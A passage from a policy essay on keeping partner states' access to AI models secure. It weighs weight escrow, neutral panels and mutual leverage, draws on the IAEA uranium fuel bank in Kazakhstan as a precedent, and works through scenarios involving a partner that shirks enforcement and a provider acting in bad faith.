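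|---|---|---|
| API access alone | 5.1 | 14.3 |
| With six months' notice | 4.7 | 16.3 |
| With older weights worth 6 a year, delivered at signature | 2.6 | 27.1 |
| With a panel that halves both arbitrary cut-offs and the punishment of shirkers | 4.3 | 21.1 |
| With current weights in escrow | 8.8 | 24.4 |

Only escrow improves both figures, because it gives the weights to a partner that the provider has wronged and nothing to a proven shirker. The calculation assumes that the panel never makes mistakes, that the partner has the processors to run the model, and that released weights lose 10% of their value each year.

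Depositing weights is risky, however, because a partner would value them highly and might try to provoke a cut-off that looked unjustified. In the example, the partner has no reason to do this, because continued access is worth about 64 in total and released weights about 56. If the weights kept their full value, as they might under a halt, their release would be worth 100 and continued access about 93, so the partner would do better if the provider broke the agreement.

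### The nuclear fuel bank in Kazakhstan

Nuclear power already has a working model for a guaranteed reserve. The IAEA owns a bank of low-enriched uranium, the main ingredient of reactor fuel, at a metallurgical plant in eastern Kazakhstan. Jawerth reports in *Fully Stocked and Operational* that the bank received its 90 tonnes in late 2019, typically enough for one full load of a 1,000-megawatt reactor or three refuellings. Donors including the United States, the European Union and Kuwait had pledged $150 million.

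The IAEA releases uranium from its fuel bank only when exceptional circumstances have disrupted a power plant's supply and the country cannot buy fuel elsewhere. The country must have a comprehensive inspection agreement with the agency, its latest inspection report must show no diversion of declared nuclear material, and the agency's board must have no open questions about inspections there. The agency's director general decides whether a request meets these conditions. The country pays the full cost of restocking the bank and may use the uranium only to make fuel for a power reactor.

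On paper, these rules meet both requirements. They bar countries with poor inspection records from using the bank and let those with good records use it even if a former supplier objects. That independence took some effort to secure. According to Rauf (2015), some supplier states wanted the IAEA to obtain their consent before passing the uranium on, but the agency's staff resisted because this would undermine the assurance. The agency also needed an agreement with Russia that shipments could cross its territory without interference.

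No country had asked for any of the fuel by August 2024, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* (2024). The release procedure is therefore untested in a real dispute. The lack of requests does not show that the bank failed, since the IAEA designed it for rare use and the commercial market supplies most countries well.

Many developing countries distrusted such schemes. In November 2009 the IAEA's board approved a separate reserve of 120 tonnes in Russia, but eight of its 35 members voted against it, including Brazil, Egypt, Malaysia and South Africa. A diplomat quoted in Horner's *IAEA Board Approves Russian Fuel Bank Plan* said the countries that withheld support feared losing their treaty right to civil nuclear technology. Some early proposals would have made recipients give up enriching their own uranium.

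The plan for the IAEA's own fuel bank stated that recipients would keep their right to enrich uranium. Horner's *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan* reports that the plan passed in December 2010 by 28 votes to none, with six abstentions. Solar Daily reported that Pakistan rejected the access conditions and stayed away from the vote. Letting recipients keep this right made the plan more acceptable but gave it less influence over enrichment. An AI reserve that required partners to abandon their own models would probably meet similar resistance.

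An AI reserve would also be harder to maintain than the fuel bank. Uranium keeps for many years, so the nine years the bank took to fill after the board's vote hardly mattered. An AI reserve would need new models every few months, as well as processors and staff to run them. The fuel bank can help one or two countries, whereas the order against Anthropic cut off users everywhere at once.

### Mutual hostages and several providers

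A partner could protect its access by controlling something the provider needs. If the provider cut off access without cause, the agreement might let the Netherlands stop servicing lithography machines, or let another partner withhold minerals or close a data-centre site. Participants at the workshop described by Stanford FSI concluded that without trust, mutual leverage matters more than assurances. Governments and commentators discuss such leverage for AI mostly as a way to secure access, without linking it to a finding that the partner has complied.

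The agreement would have to let the partner retaliate only after the panel had found in its favour. Otherwise, the partner could shirk enforcement safely. A hostage may also lose its value over time. Chicago Policy Review warns that the more indispensable a foreign supplier becomes, the more pressure Washington is under to build a domestic replacement. Most partners have nothing comparable to ASML. They could stop enforcing, but that would weaken the restraint the agreement was meant to secure.

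Several providers could agree to the same terms. If one cut off a partner without cause, the others would keep serving it, but all of them would suspend service if the partner were proven to be shirking enforcement. Nuclear fuel is again an analogous case, since Britain, Russia and the United States each set up supply assurances in 2010 and 2011. But governments that seek several AI suppliers usually want them to compete, not to suspend service together.

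If two providers each had an independent 20% chance per year of arbitrarily cutting off a partner, both would do so in the same year only 4% of the time. Two American companies would offer little of that protection, because one government order could make both cut off access. Providers in rival states would be more independent, but one of them might keep serving a partner that had been shown not to enforce the restraint, in order to win its business. The partner would then have a better alternative to the access it lost, which could end its incentive to enforce.

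### A missed target, step by step

Suppose an agreement combines several of these designs. The partner promises to search 250 high-risk shipments each quarter. It receives the newest models by API and runs an older one on sealed machines in its hospitals. The provider may slow the service on its own, but needs a three-member panel's approval to reduce it further.

- **April:** The partner reports only 120 searches for the first quarter. The provider gives notice of a breach and asks for an explanation.
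- **May:** The partner has no convincing plan to catch up, so on 15 May the provider slows the service for government offices. Hospitals are unaffected.
- **July:** The second-quarter report shows 130 searches. The provider proposes to halve the government's use of the API, and the partner appeals. It blames a port strike and says the provider never passed on the names of suspect buyers.
- **September:** On 1 September the panel rules that the strike explains only 40 of the 250 missing searches. It approves the reduction until the partner has met its target for three months in a row, and orders the provider to hand over the names.
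- **December:** The partner has met the target since September, and the provider restores full service.

If the slower service takes away a tenth of what the partner gains from access over its outside option, and the reduction takes away half, the partner loses about 0.9 in all. It saved about 0.7 by doing half its searches for eight months. The penalty is therefore just large enough to deter shirking if the shortfall is certain to come to light. With only an even chance of detection, the partner would gain by shirking, and the provider would need a longer suspension.

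Officers could also easily inflate a count of searches by opening hundreds of harmless containers and ignoring suspicious ones. The panel would therefore need to look at prosecutions and traced shipments too.

### The same year with a provider in bad faith

This time the partner completes all its searches, but the provider wants it to drop a tax on foreign technology companies. In July the provider claims to have secret intelligence about large-scale smuggling and proposes to halve the partner's access. The partner appeals, and the panel offers to examine the intelligence in private. The provider refuses to supply it, and on 1 September the panel rejects the reduction.

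A provider that cared about its reputation might stop there. Suppose instead that the provider's government declares an emergency and closes every account the same day. The hospitals keep their sealed model, because the partner and the neutral body can renew its licence without the provider. The panel finds the cut-off unjustified and orders the release of whatever the provider has placed in escrow. By December the partner's newest model is falling behind, but its public services still work. The provider has lost a customer, and the partner no longer searches cargo on its behalf.

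A more careful provider would leave the accounts open and quietly supply a weaker model. Chicago Policy Review points out that the provider still controls the performance, tools and updates of a hosted model after the customer starts using it. The partner could check for this by running the same test tasks every week and comparing its results with those of the provider's domestic customers.

### Dangerous weights, slow panels and emergency powers

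Releasing weights to compensate a partner could spread the dangerous capability the agreement was meant to contain, possibly to many states at once. If every partner had held a right to such compensation in June 2026, one American order might have entitled all of them to the weights of a model that the US government considered too dangerous for foreigners to use.

A safer arrangement would have the neutral agent keep the weights and run the model for the wronged partner, with the original safeguards in place. The partner's use of the model would be limited and monitored, much as the fuel bank supplies uranium for one purpose under inspection. The agent would need secure data centres and the skill to monitor misuse, and would become a target for thieves. Holding money in escrow avoids these dangers, but money cannot replace the model in public services that depend on it, such as a tax office.

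A panel that takes six weeks to rule is fast enough to judge neglected cargo inspections but much too slow to stop a cyberattack. The agreement could therefore let the provider suspend particular accounts immediately for misuse of the model itself, with the suspension ending after two weeks unless the panel extended it. For weak enforcement, the provider would have to wait for a ruling. Even two weeks would be a long time for a hospital with no fallback, so this arrangement works best alongside a sealed older model.

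The hardest problem arises when a government overrides the contract on security grounds. Lawfare explains that the EU's proposed cloud rules are based on the reasoning that a provider subject to US law must comply with US orders. Even after the controls on Anthropic's models ended, the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). A clause that forbids a cut-off can give the partner a claim to compensation, but it cannot keep an American server running if a federal order requires a shutdown.

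Partners can firmly protect their access only with something already beyond the provider's reach, such as a sealed machine with a neutral licence, a deposit held abroad or their own control over supplies. The provider's government would have to permit these arrangements in advance and give up its right to approve each later use, as the fuel bank's suppliers did. It would be most reluctant to do this for its newest models, so partners could probably secure firm protection only for older ones.

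### An American guarantee of access

The United States could also reduce the need for such arrangements by promising not to cut off compliant partners. Reiners argues that it should guarantee Europeans access to American AI, because Washington wants Europe to adopt American technology and fear of a cut-off makes cheap Chinese open-weight models more attractive. He notes that the Trump administration accepted similar reasoning in 2025, when it relaxed limits on Nvidia's sales to China to avoid losing the market to Huawei. Brookings likewise argues that Washington cannot export its full range of AI technology if it denies foreigners the most advanced models.

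Chicago Policy Review proposes terms that come close to a bargain over enforcement. Allies with better access would commit to common cybersecurity standards, incident reporting, controls on who uses the models and limits on passing them on. In return, they would get protection against abrupt withdrawal, and the provider would revoke access only as an emergency safeguard, not as a routine source of leverage. The provider would then need another penalty for poor customs work, such as delayed access to new models.

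A guarantee might not survive a change of president. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. A promise that would be believable if a state's intentions were fixed may fail because its leaders or their aims can change. They are writing about promises to adversaries, but a partner deciding whether to rely on American models for ten years faces the same doubt. Stanford FSI lists credibility across administrations as an unsolved question, especially for countries with little bargaining power. CNAS also thinks verbal assurances from Washington will not be enough.

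Putting the guarantee into law would make it harder to drop, though Congress rewrote the terms of India's fuel supply 15 years after that agreement began. A shorter guarantee may be easier to believe. Washington could guarantee two years of access at a time and renew the guarantee every year while the partner complied. A new president who wanted to end it would still owe the partner at least a year of service, which would be enough time to arrange another supplier. The emergency exception would remain the main risk.
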